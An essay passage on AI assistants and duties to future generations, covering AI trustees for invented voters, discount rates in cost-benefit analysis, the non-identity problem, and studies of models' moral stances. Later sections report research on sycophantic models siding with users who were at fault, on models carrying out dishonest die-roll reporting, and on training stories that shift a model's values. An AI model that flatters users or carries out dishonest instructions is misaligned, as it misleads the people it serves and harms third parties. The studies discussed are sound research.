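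One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As a delegate, the model voted against universal healthcare for her, citing her belief in individual responsibility. As a trustee, it gave these scores:

| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare passes | 55 | 70 |
| Universal healthcare fails | 75 | 50 |

With equal weights, both outcomes average 62.5. If the long term gets more than half the weight, Maria's trustee votes for the policy that her delegate opposed.

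Across the invented voters, the trustee with a long-term weighting moved towards the model's default, which is the answer the model gave with no voter in the prompt. All four models favoured more immigration by default, and average support for it rose from 59 per cent under delegates to 92 per cent under trustees. The shift was very uneven. The next table gives the percentage of votes on contested issues that matched the default.

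| Invented voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19 | 62 |
| Independents | 78 | 81 |
| Democrats | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

On the issues where experts agree, three of the four models moved towards the expert view when they acted as trustees, while GPT-4o mini gave unstable answers. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. But the models' default views on these issues almost always matched the experts', so a trustee would have voted the same way whether it reasoned well or fell back on its default. Results on the contested issues suggest that falling back on the default explains at least part of the shift.

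"Long-term" here also meant only up to 30 years ahead in the life of one living voter. Suppose a sea wall would cost her something in every five-year period and protect only people living there after the thirtieth year. Her trustee would vote against it at every possible weighting, because the sum includes no period in which the wall helps anyone. Someone could rewrite the prompt so that the model scored the life of a person born in 2100, but that test is not among the reported experiments. It would also remove a safeguard, because a person born in 2100 could not compare the trustee's vote with their own and object, as a real Maria could. The vote would depend on the model's judgement alone, and this study suggests that a model left to its own judgement gives its default.

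### Who could tell that it was wrong?

In *The Politics of Non-Existence*, Setälä (2024) distinguishes two ways a democracy can fail future generations. *Misrepresentation* means getting their interests wrong, through ignorance, bias or self-serving argument. *Negligence* means failing to take those interests properly into account, which she treats as a problem of motivation.

An AI seems better suited to the first problem. It can read the flood models, follow a policy's effects over a century and point out which groups a plan leaves out. The letters were partly an attempt to solve the second problem, and they produced concern but no action.

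Future people can't authorise whoever speaks for them, vote that person out or answer back in a debate. Setälä warns that this leaves room for opportunistic claims. Suppose an oil-exporting state and a low-lying island each bring a proxy for future generations to a summit. The exporter's proxy says people in 2150 will want the wealth that oil can bring, and the island's proxy says they will want land to live on. Each follows its instructions faithfully. Inspecting those instructions would help delegates, but they could not ask anyone in 2150 which proxy was right.

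We can be confident without an AI's help that people in 2150 will want clean water, enough food and a tolerable climate. An AI proxy would be most useful on the hard trade-offs, where it is also hardest to check. For example, it could accept Broome's plan as better than inaction, or reject it on Gardiner's ground that it resembles extortion. Two honest human trustees could disagree about that, and they would disagree even more about what we owe to people whose existence depends on our choices.

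Researchers could partly test the method by training a model only on texts written before 1950, asking it what people in 2000 would want from the decisions of 1950, and comparing its answers with what people in 2000 said. A poor match would be a strong reason to distrust such proxies, while a good match would be weaker evidence for them, because fifty years is a short test for a problem that lasts centuries, and because knowing what people want does not settle how much those wishes should count against the wishes of the living.

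Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but welcome their help in informal public debate. One of their objections to letting models represent voters is that citizens who hand politics to an agent lose the good of taking part, and the chance to change their minds by meeting people they disagree with. That objection has little force here, since the unborn could not have taken part anyway. Another is that the losing side needs a reason to accept a decision. Anyone can see how a majority vote produced its result, but nobody can retrace how a language model reached its verdict. This objection is stronger when the model represents future people. Residents of a mining town who lost their livelihoods because software voted on behalf of people who do not yet exist could fairly ask why they should comply.

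Living people can also speak for future generations, and more transparently. Setälä describes experiments by Hara and colleagues in which half the participants in a deliberation took the role of future generations, and dressed for it, while the other half represented the present. The exercise changed which policies people prioritized and made the conflicts between generations explicit. Like an AI, the stand-ins had to guess what future people would want, but their opponents could question them. A resident who argues for a sea wall on behalf of people living in 2060 will pay for it through her own taxes, which gives her neighbours some reason to take her seriously.

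### Advice, delay or veto

How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on its powers. In the earlier case of ten users, each act brings the living a net gain of 1 and does 10 in harm to later people. If future people had an eleventh seat with one vote, they would lose by ten to one. If that seat had a veto, it would stop all ten acts, so the living would lose 10 and later people would be spared 100. But if the proxy had overestimated the harm, and each act really did only 0.5 in harm to later people, the same veto would make the living lose 10 to spare later people 5. A proxy that could only advise would do less harm if its estimate were wrong, but also less good if it were right.

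Several countries have faced this choice with human officials. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a 2026 report by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues for the democracy organisation International IDEA, reviews commissioners, ombudspersons and research bodies that represent future generations. Almost all of them can only consult, publish and recommend. Many help to set the agenda or evaluate policies afterwards, but few have a role when governments write and adopt the policy.

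The best-known example is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, a post created by a 2015 act. The commissioner argued that a planned £1.4 billion motorway around Newport was incompatible with the act, and that the money would do more good in public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families had no car. The government dropped the road in 2019, and the first minister said the act had been instrumental. Averchenkova and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the commissioner's influence from the act's, or the act's from that of other factors. The commissioner cannot stop a project, but can formally review a public body, which must publish its reasons if it rejects the recommendations.

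Israel and Hungary gave their officials for future generations stronger powers, including delaying legislation and taking legal action, and politicians came to see both offices as intrusive. Israel's commissioner lasted for one parliamentary term. The official objection was that the commissioner had no legitimate claim to represent future generations, though Setälä suspects that the real reason may have been a clash with strong present interests. Hungary dissolved its separate ombudsman in 2011 and has had a deputy commissioner within its human rights institution since 2012.

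Two abolished offices are a small sample, but they illustrate a problem for any proxy: the living people who created these offices could abolish them as soon as they became inconvenient. An AI proxy would be even easier to neutralize, because someone could quietly edit its instructions while leaving it in office.

Averchenkova and colleagues describe a middle course, borrowed from climate governance, in which a government would have to consider the advice at critical stages and explain publicly whenever it did not follow it. This would suit an AI better than a veto would. An AI proxy could say that a port expansion assumes a sea level that most projections exceed by 2080, and engineers could check that claim without trusting the proxy. Ministers who went ahead would have to respond, and voters would decide whether the response was good enough. This arrangement would not help much if most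 voters were content to leave the consequences to somebody else.

### Gardiner's convention

In 2014 Gardiner called for a global constitutional convention focused on future generations, to work out what new institutions the problem needs and how to create them. On this approach, a convention with a mandate from many countries would decide who appoints a proxy, who may read its instructions and what it may delay, instead of a software company or a single ministry.

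Living people would fill every seat, so the convention could reproduce the bias it is supposed to correct. There is some reason to expect better, because delegates would be choosing rules for everybody. As with the ten users, even a weak concern for the future has more influence on that kind of choice than on a single booking or national budget.

Agreeing on the wording of a global charter for future generations would be easier than getting states to act on it. Averchenkova and colleagues note that fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s, and more than half did by 2021. Global emissions kept rising throughout. A charter would also need ratification by the states it would restrain, and the largest exporters of coal and oil would gain the most by staying out. Assistants could draft the charter in every language and estimate what each clause would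 mean for people in 2100, but that would not give an exporter a reason to sign.

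## What does an assistant assume where moral theory is unsettled?

An assistant that estimates what a climate charter would mean for people in 2100 has to put a value on what happens to them, and moral theorists don't agree on what that value should be. Such gaps in moral theory make up the theoretical storm, which Gardiner named in 2006 without discussing its problems in detail. But users will ask assistants practical questions whose answers depend on how those problems are resolved.

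### What a later loss is worth today

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates with a social discount rate, the percentage by which a society reduces the value of a benefit or harm for each year it is delayed. At 1.4 per cent, damage of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $249,000 today, and at 5 per cent as about $7,600. A government that used the lower rate would be willing to spend about 33 times as much to prevent it.

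Nicholas Stern used roughly the lower rate in his 2006 review for the British government, which called for early and deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his economic models of climate change, used rates close to the higher one. He concluded, as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts, that policy should act moderately and slowly. Both men worked with the Ramsey formula:

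*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The pure rate of time preference, *ρ*, reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because it comes later. *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if *η* is 2, a quarter as much.

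Stern set *ρ* at 0.1 per cent and *η* at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3 per cent. Nordhaus's 2007 model used a *ρ* of 1.5 per cent and an *η* of 2. The table starts with Stern's values and makes one change at a time until the discount rate reaches 5 per cent.

| Change | *ρ* (%) | *η* | *g* (%) | *r* (%) | $1 million of damage in 100 years counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's values | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | $249,000 |
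| Raise *ρ* | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | $63,000 |
| Raise *η* as well | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 4.1 | $18,000 |
| Raise growth as well | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 5.0 | $7,600 |

Raising *ρ*, the rate of pure time preference, is enough on its own to remove three-quarters of the value. Stern thought a person's suffering matters equally whenever she is born, so he set *ρ* at 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, about one in ten over a century. On this view, market interest rates do not count against him, because they reflect how living people trade their own money over time, and people who will be born in 2126 cannot take part in those trades.

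Nordhaus replied that economists should not replace the public's preferences with their own ethics, and should take the discount rate from the returns people get on investments. If ordinary investments earn 5 per cent, $7,600 invested today will grow to $1 million in 100 years. Anyone who spends more than $7,600 to prevent $1 million of damage a century from now leaves later people worse off than the investment would have. The argument is strong only if someone invests the money and every generation in between leaves it alone. Broome's plan for cutting emissions without sacrifice had the same weakness.

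The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that Stern's values would also require each generation to save 97.5 per cent of its output for its successors in a simple economy where investment earns 4 per cent and technology does not improve. Dasgupta agreed with Stern about *ρ* but concluded that *η* should be higher; an *η* of 2 halves the required saving.

A higher *η* gives less weight to the claims of later people only if they are richer than we are. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, Stern's values would give a discount rate of −0.9 per cent, and the $1 million would count for about $2.5 million. Even Nordhaus's values would give −0.5 per cent and about $1.6 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that later people will be richer, which Gardiner questions.

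### Whom does the damage harm?

A discounted sum adds up welfare at each date regardless of whose it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why it is hard to say whose welfare is at stake. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. Energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy.

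Suppose a country burns cheap coal, and a woman living on its flooded coast in 2200 has a hard life that is still worth living. Burning less coal would not have made her better off, because she would never have been born. If an act harms people only when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, burning the coal harmed neither her nor anyone else alive in 2200. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

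Few philosophers conclude that the coal was harmless. Parfit compared outcomes without asking who is in them. If coal leads to 1,000 people with a welfare of 60 each, and restraint leads to a different 1,000 with 80 each, restraint is better even though coal makes no particular person worse off. The comparison is harder when the populations differ in size. If coal leads to 1,500 people at 60, total welfare is higher with coal, at 90,000 against 80,000, but average welfare is still higher with restraint. Maximising the total implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

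Other philosophers keep the idea of harm to particular people but define it differently. They hold that we wrong the woman on the coast if we bring about a life in which she lacks something everyone has a right to, such as safe water. This explains why causing a catastrophe is wrong, but it gives us little reason to protect people who will be comfortable anyway, only less so than others would have been in their place.

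The non-identity problem does not affect all climate damage, because some of the people today's emissions will harm are already alive. It matters more for damage in later centuries. An economist who sums welfare across those centuries has already sided with Parfit, usually without saying so.

### Acting without reliable odds

Nobody has reliable odds for the damage that 3 °C of warming would do in 2150. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) criticizes economists who specify these damages for commonly proceeding with "incredible certitude". The usual method is to multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results, so the total can depend heavily on a guessed probability. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 trillion adds $100 billion to the expected loss, while a one-in-100,000 chance adds $1 billion.

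We could treat the discount rate as uncertain. Suppose 1.4 and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right. At the midpoint of 3.2 per cent, $1 million of damage in 100 years has a present value of about $43,000. But the average of the present values at 1.4 and 5 per cent is about $128,000, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1 per cent. Over ten years, the same method gives about 3 per cent. The rate falls with time because the 5 per cent case contributes almost nothing to the average when the damage is far enough away.

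Economists call this single rate the certainty-equivalent rate. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses a declining one, based on evidence about how uncertain future interest rates are. But interest rates are a matter of fact, whereas Stern and Nordhaus also disagree about values. It is unclear what it would mean for each to have a 50 per cent chance of being right about how much an unborn person matters, or who should set the percentages.

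### Animals and nature

The victims of Gardiner's ecological storm are other species, which cannot bargain, vote or retaliate. Philosophers disagree about whether animals matter for their own sake or only because people value them. Even those who give animals moral weight disagree about what to protect. If rats are wiping out a colony of rare seabirds, someone who cares about each animal's suffering may object to poisoning the rats, while someone who cares about species will probably support it.

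Climate policy raises the same disagreement. A sea wall protects houses, but it can drown the saltmarsh in front of it, because the marsh can no longer move inland as the sea rises. Economic models usually measure social welfare by gross world product, which *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* acknowledges as a limitation of the work it describes. A marsh that nobody pays for adds nothing to that figure, so its worms and wading birds count only if somebody decides to include them.

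### Does the sea wall pay off?

Suppose a town asks its assistant whether a sea wall "pays off". The wall costs $10 million and would prevent an average of $250,000 of flood damage a year for 100 years. The assistant has to choose a discount rate, and it might reasonably look for an official one.

Governments disagree on the discount rate, however, and so do successive administrations of the same government. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 work on the cost of greenhouse gases used a near-term rate of 2 per cent. French guidelines from the same year, which *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) applies to particle physics, recommend 3.2 per cent for projects lasting up to 2070 and allow about 2.5 per cent for very long, low-risk ones. American regulators were traditionally advised to use 3 to 7 per cent. According to *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations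 depends on non-climate benefits* (2025), the Biden administration briefly encouraged 2 per cent or less before the earlier guidance returned.

| Yearly rate, held constant | Where it comes from | Damage prevented, at today's value | Gain or loss from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $13.4 million | +$3.4 million |
| 2% | US Environmental Protection Agency | $10.8 million | +$0.8 million |
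| 2.5% | France, very long projects | $9.2 million | −$0.8 million |
| 3% | Traditional US guidance, lower end | $7.9 million | −$2.1 million |
| 5% | Close to Nordhaus | $5.0 million | −$5.0 million |
| 7% | Traditional US guidance, upper end | $3.6 million | −$6.4 million |

The wall's benefits exceed its costs at any discount rate below about 2.2 per cent. The result also depends on the end date. If the assistant stops counting after 30 years, as it might for an ordinary building project, the costs exceed the benefits even at 1.4 per cent. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) describes the same effect in models of energy systems, where the preferred option can change with the discount rate and the final year. The result depends, too, on whose interests count. If the assistant adds $4 million to the wall's costs for the drowned marsh, the costs exceed the benefits at every rate in the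 table.

*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* describes a method that uses the whole range of rates in the literature instead of a single rate. The analyst chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where maximum regret is the most the town could lose by choosing wrongly. If the range runs from 1.4 to 5 per cent, building has a maximum regret of $5 million and not building has one of $3.4 million, so the town should not build. If the range stops at 3 per cent, the maximum regret of building falls to $2.1 million, so the town should build. The method therefore replaces the dispute about the right rate with one about where the range should begin and end.

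The method may give a clearer answer for global emissions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) found that rapid cuts remained the cautious choice under both its main discounting rule and a higher discount rate. The higher rate is a useful test because it usually favours weaker policy.

The same choices arise even in a household's question about a gas boiler. Suppose a heat pump costs €4,000 more than a boiler, saves €200 a year for 15 years and avoids 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the assistant counts only the household, the savings are worth about €2,100 at a discount rate of 5 per cent and €2,700 at 1.4 per cent, so the heat pump isn't worth the extra cost at either rate. If the assistant also counts the carbon dioxide at €50 a tonne, the heat pump is just worth it at 1.4 per cent but not at 5. At €300 a tonne it is easily worth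 it at both rates, and the choice of whom to count matters more than the discount rate.

In the boiler case, an obedient assistant would ignore carbon emissions unless the household cared about them. That settles whose interests count, but not which discount rate to use. In the town's case, obedience may settle neither question, because a council can represent its present voters, future residents or the marsh, and may never have said which.

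### What models know and what they mention

Models already know most of the considerations that bear on such questions. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should contain. Models had scored poorly when they answered the dilemmas in free form. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the checklists, three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. The comparison slightly favours the models because they can write longer lists. In one sample, GPT-5.4 averaged about 36 items a case, while the philosophers averaged 23.

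The same three models covered only 68 to 72 per cent of the points in their free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar blame much of that gap on overly specific checklists, and reasonably add that no good answer includes every consideration. But a town council gets a free-form answer, and if the model knows about the discount rate but leaves it out, the council will not learn that there was a choice to make.

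One of the dilemmas concerns an AI that runs a global system for cooling the climate. Releasing aerosols at once would prevent deaths in a heat wave, but preliminary evidence suggests that it might disrupt the monsoon. Zhu and Lazar compared the philosopher's checklist with one by DeepSeek V3.2 Exp and give examples of points that appeared in only one of them. Only the model's checklist included the risk of irreversible effects, the option of a partial or regional release, and the need to monitor results. The philosopher, but not the model, asked whether the AI had a duty to tell humans about the dilemma and how its decision would affect public trust.

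In these examples, the model's list focused more on how to run the intervention, while the philosopher's focused more on whether an AI should settle the matter by itself. This comparison covers only one case and one model. Neither list settles how many deaths in a heat wave would justify a given risk to the farmers who depend on the monsoon. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method does not fully test whether a model's final recommendation is reasonable.

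### A stance that training can shift

The weight a model gives to future people can change for reasons that have little to do with argument. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories. In each story, one character argued for either safeguarding future generations or helping people alive today, and another asked questions. Small details, such as a sweatshirt or a cup, linked the first character to a university.

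In one set of stories, characters who argued for the future came from elite universities such as Yale, and those who argued for the present came from less prestigious ones. A second set reversed this, and a third assigned universities at random. The researchers then asked each model open-ended questions about moral priorities and had it choose between fictional charities.

| Training | Future-focused answers to open questions | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
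|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Stories with universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters argue for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters argue for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Changing just the names on the sweatshirts raised the share of future-focused answers from 21 to 55 per cent. The researchers think that the model learns most from characters whose role resembles its own, and that it represents an AI assistant as similar to a graduate of an elite university.

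In the second row, stories that gave neither side an advantage hardly changed the answers to open questions, but they raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity more than fourfold. A developer who checked only the open questions would have concluded that the training had no effect. The experiment used concentrated sets of artificial stories, and in related tests some effects weakened considerably when the stories were mixed with other text. Ordinary training may therefore cause smaller shifts, which developers could easily miss.

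### The prices and the animals in the sum

Researchers have tested models' discount rates mostly with questions about a user's own money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o discounts such money hyperbolically, at a rate that falls as the delay grows. The price a model puts on carbon is an indirect test of how it values harm to society. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what it should cost. Most answers fell between €50 and €200, below the German Environment Agency's estimate of €300, which uses a time preference of 1 per cent.

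A low price could reflect a high discount rate, a modest estimate of the damage or the influence of familiar market prices. Permits in the European Union sold for about €73 on average in 2025, and eleven of the models gave answers of up to €100. Kunkel and colleagues warn against concluding much from these questions, because some answers about the value of nature changed by orders of magnitude when the question asked for trillions instead of billions.

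Most of the models nevertheless expressed greener attitudes than the average German. Their attitudes also shifted with the user's stated profession. Kunkel and colleagues had three models answer the same questionnaire after the user introduced herself as, for example, a chief financial officer or an employee of an environmental group. On a plane with two ten-point scales, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved an average of 1.93 points from its usual position and GPT-5.2 moved 0.74. The financial officer and the environmental group's employee may therefore get different assumptions from the same assistant without asking for them.

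AI models often recognise speciesism, or discrimination by species, without judging it wrong. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur in 49 per cent of cases and for meat in 28 per cent, which roughly follows Western custom.

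In a separate test, seven models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than people showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, the models had no preference, whereas people still chose the human. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and the tests cover individual animals, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would value a marsh.

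Judging a statement is also different from acting on the judgement. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier animal-welfare tests measured what models write, not what they do with tools. The council's assistant could write a thoughtful paragraph about wading birds and still leave the birds out of the spreadsheet.

### One answer for everyone, or a visible choice

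If hundreds of millions of people ask a few models whether something pays off, those models could spread one contested answer far more widely than any economist could. Human advisers also make hidden assumptions, but these vary, so a town that consults two advisers may discover that an assumption is contested, while two towns that consult the same model may not. An update to the model could also change the answer for all its users at once. Users' own views might then follow, an effect that *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) claims in its title.

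The evidence so far does not show models converging on one answer. The carbon prices they give differ several-fold, and their attitudes shift towards the user's. This shift may be worse than convergence in one respect, because each user then hears her own assumptions repeated as if they were expert advice. A high discount rate is also convenient for anyone who would rather do nothing.

Assistants could instead show the assumption. Few councils will commission six versions of a cost-benefit analysis, but an assistant can produce them in seconds and report that the wall pays off at any discount rate below 2.2 per cent. Councillors could then argue about how much they owe the town's residents in 2126, a question they are entitled to answer. Whoever writes the report still chooses which assumptions to show, so a table of discount rates that left out the marsh would only appear neutral.

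It is more doubtful whether this would improve moral theory. Stern and Nordhaus understood each other's arguments, so a longer list of considerations would not have reconciled them. Assistants might help more by gathering evidence about what people think. *What is the general Welfare?* observes that researchers choose the discount rate themselves, although they could in principle ask the living about fairness between generations. Assistants could put that question to very large numbers of people, with worked examples, but the answers would come only from the living, who gain from a high discount rate.

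For now, an assistant is more likely to assume a discount rate without saying so, because a council has to know that the rate matters before it can ask for the calculation at several rates. Developers could change this by having the assistant, by default, state the rate at which a project stops paying off whenever that rate falls within the range governments use.

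## Do assistants supply excuses for doing nothing?

A council that doesn't want to pay for a sea wall can ask its assistant for a respectable discount rate at which the wall loses money, and the assistant will find one. Nobody has lied, and the councillors may believe they looked into the question. Moral corruption often works this way. Gardiner suspects it matters more in practice than any of the three storms.

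In his book, Gardiner takes a fuller definition of moral corruption from Kant, which Di Paola (2013) quotes in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*. Moral corruption is a tendency to rationalise by casting doubt on whether a moral claim is valid or strict, and by twisting the claim to suit our wishes. The claim then loses whatever made us respect it.

### Eight ways to avoid the question

Gardiner's 2006 paper lists eight strategies of corruption and leaves most of them undefined. The examples in this table illustrate the ordinary meaning of his terms.

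| Strategy | What it might look like | What an assistant could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Discussing another country's coal plants whenever someone mentions your own | A fresh change of subject each time |
| Complacency | Assuming that somebody competent has the matter in hand | A finished plan that nobody feels a need to check |
| Unreasonable doubt | Demanding a certainty that no science can give | A fluent critique of any finding |
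| Selective attention | Dwelling on the cost of acting and ignoring the cost of delay | A list of true points on one side |
| Delusion | Believing that a weak pledge solves the problem | Agreement |
| Pandering | Telling voters what they want to hear | A different speech for each group |
| False witness | Misreporting what people think or what scientists found | Letters in other people's names |
| Hypocrisy | Announcing a target with no plan to meet it | A polished announcement |

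People could find excuses for doing nothing without computers, but a good excuse used to take some knowledge and effort, or help from a clever friend. An assistant can supply one in seconds.

Gardiner explains only selective attention at any length. Politicians who want to delay action talk about scientific uncertainty, calculations with high discount rates, and how much everyone's way of life would have to change. They say less about the scientific consensus or what each generation gains by passing costs to the next.

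Gardiner's suspicion about scholars rests on two features of the global storm that make it a comfortable model for people alive now. The model draws attention to international politics and uncertainty, which give reasons to hesitate, and away from duties to later generations, which give reasons to act. It also assumes that states already represent their future citizens, which leaves the conflict between generations out of the analysis. He raises this as an unpleasant possibility and does not claim to have shown it.

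Research on AI agents has the same emphasis. Most experiments test whether agents using a shared resource at the same time can preserve it, and Hauser's review found that studies of AI players had not yet covered dilemmas between generations. This may only be because a shared pool is easier to simulate. Still, a model trained on climate literature that focuses mainly on free-riding will probably explain inaction as a failure of cooperation between states, unless the user asks about future generations.

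### John Dashwood's promise

Gardiner's main illustration in the book comes from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will look after his stepmother and half-sisters, and he plans to give each of the three sisters £1,000. His wife Fanny argues that half-sisters hardly count as relations and that the money belongs to their own little boy. The gift shrinks to £500 each, then to an occasional £50, and finally to presents of fish and game and help with moving house. Without ever deciding to break his promise, John comes to believe that it required only these small favors.

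An assistant could easily play Fanny's part, even without her interest in the money. Gardiner says he is much more concerned with John than with Fanny, because John accepts the arguments and makes the decision.

Di Paola thinks the comparison assumes too much, because John made a promise, whereas people alive today have promised nothing to the people of 2200. Without a promise, Gardiner needs some other clear duty that people are talking themselves out of, and by his own account our theories of such duties are weak. Di Paola also objects that Gardiner's "we" covers too many kinds of agent. A government answers first to its living citizens and a company to its living shareholders, so their short horizons may be defensible. Short horizons are harder to defend in individuals, because we usually expect personal morality to be impartial.

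Di Paola's other objection concerns the remedy. Gardiner traces the storm to short-term motives, yet he treats corruption mainly as bad reasoning. Someone can reason well about the climate and still not care enough to act. Di Paola proposes that individuals make *resolves*, firm intentions that they may adopt for any reason and then keep whatever other people do. One of his examples is growing food in a city garden instead of buying imports.

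Gardiner replies that we did make a promise. Almost every state ratified the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which governments committed themselves to protecting present and future generations. He adds that the promise makes only a small difference, because the reasons for making it would bind us anyway. He also thinks we can recognise clear cases of wrongdoing even when our theory is weak. He finds resolves too rigid, since a virtuous person stays open to reasons and new information.

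The point about the promise is strongest for governments, which signed the convention and are among the agents whose short horizons Di Paola was readiest to excuse. Households signed nothing, so for them the reply depends more on the claim that the reasons are binding even without a promise. Many people accept that claim, but Di Paola thinks nobody has established it.

The dispute affects how an assistant could help a person who wants to act well. It can point out bad arguments if she mainly reasons badly, or help her keep a resolution if she mainly lacks willpower. For example, she could tell it to book trains for every journey under eight hours, and it would do so even on a morning when she might have talked herself into flying. But an obedient assistant will drop the rule as soon as she tells it to, and will also write a justification if she wants one.

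### "Give me reasons why my flights do not matter"

Suppose Anna takes several long flights a year, which together emit 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and she types that request. An answer meant only to please her would give the middle column of the table, while an honest answer would also include the last column.

| Reason | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Her share is tiny | The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so hers is one part in ten billion | At the German Environment Agency's €300 a tonne, 4 tonnes do €1,200 of harm |
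| The plane would fly anyway | One empty seat rarely cancels a flight | Airlines plan their schedules around the number of seats they sell |
| Later people will be richer | Many economic projections assume so | Severe warming could make them poorer, and those it harms most may never share in the growth |
| Others emit far more | Many do | Their emissions do not reduce the harm from hers |

Every statement in the middle column is true, and the only fault is in which facts were selected. An answer that described only flooded villages would be selective too, and it might leave out a good reason for one of the flights, such as visiting a dying parent.

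Honesty does not require the assistant to refuse. A student preparing for a debate might send the same words and want only one side. The assistant could give Anna the reasons she asked for, say that they are one side of the case, and mention the strongest points against them. Obeying her is not enough to settle which answer she should get. The first list does what her sentence literally asks, but it serves her badly if she is trying to decide whether to keep flying, though she may still like it better.

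### Flattery and the wish to make amends

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

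Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most forum users had blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed them or did not. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or not. The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the others.

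| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects did not depend on how friendly the reply sounded or on whether participants believed an AI had written it. They were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, and people may think this of a machine without good reason.

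Participants also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings may therefore make it more flattering without intending to.

An analysis in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* comes close to measuring selective attention. The flattering answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may be why flattered people were less willing to apologise. The analysis was exploratory, so it supports this explanation but doesn't establish it.

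None of these experiments concerned the climate, and they recorded what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologised. The effect was also smallest in the most realistic experiment. Flattery could be more harmful with climate change, however, because the other person never appears. A friend whom Anna has hurt may ring her the next day and give her side of the story, but someone living on a flooded coast in 2126 cannot.

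### Cheating without having to ask for it

Gardiner thinks corruption lets a generation exploit others without admitting it, even to itself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something similar with money at stake in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In their main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine.

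About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they set a machine a general goal between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty. They could favour profit without telling the machine to misreport a roll. The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that requests for cheating also rose when people trained the machine on examples. It made no difference whether participants had chosen to delegate or had to.

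Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person to carry out. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people did not always ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the human. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not end it. A firm that once needed a willing employee to falsify its emissions report might therefore find an assistant more compliant.

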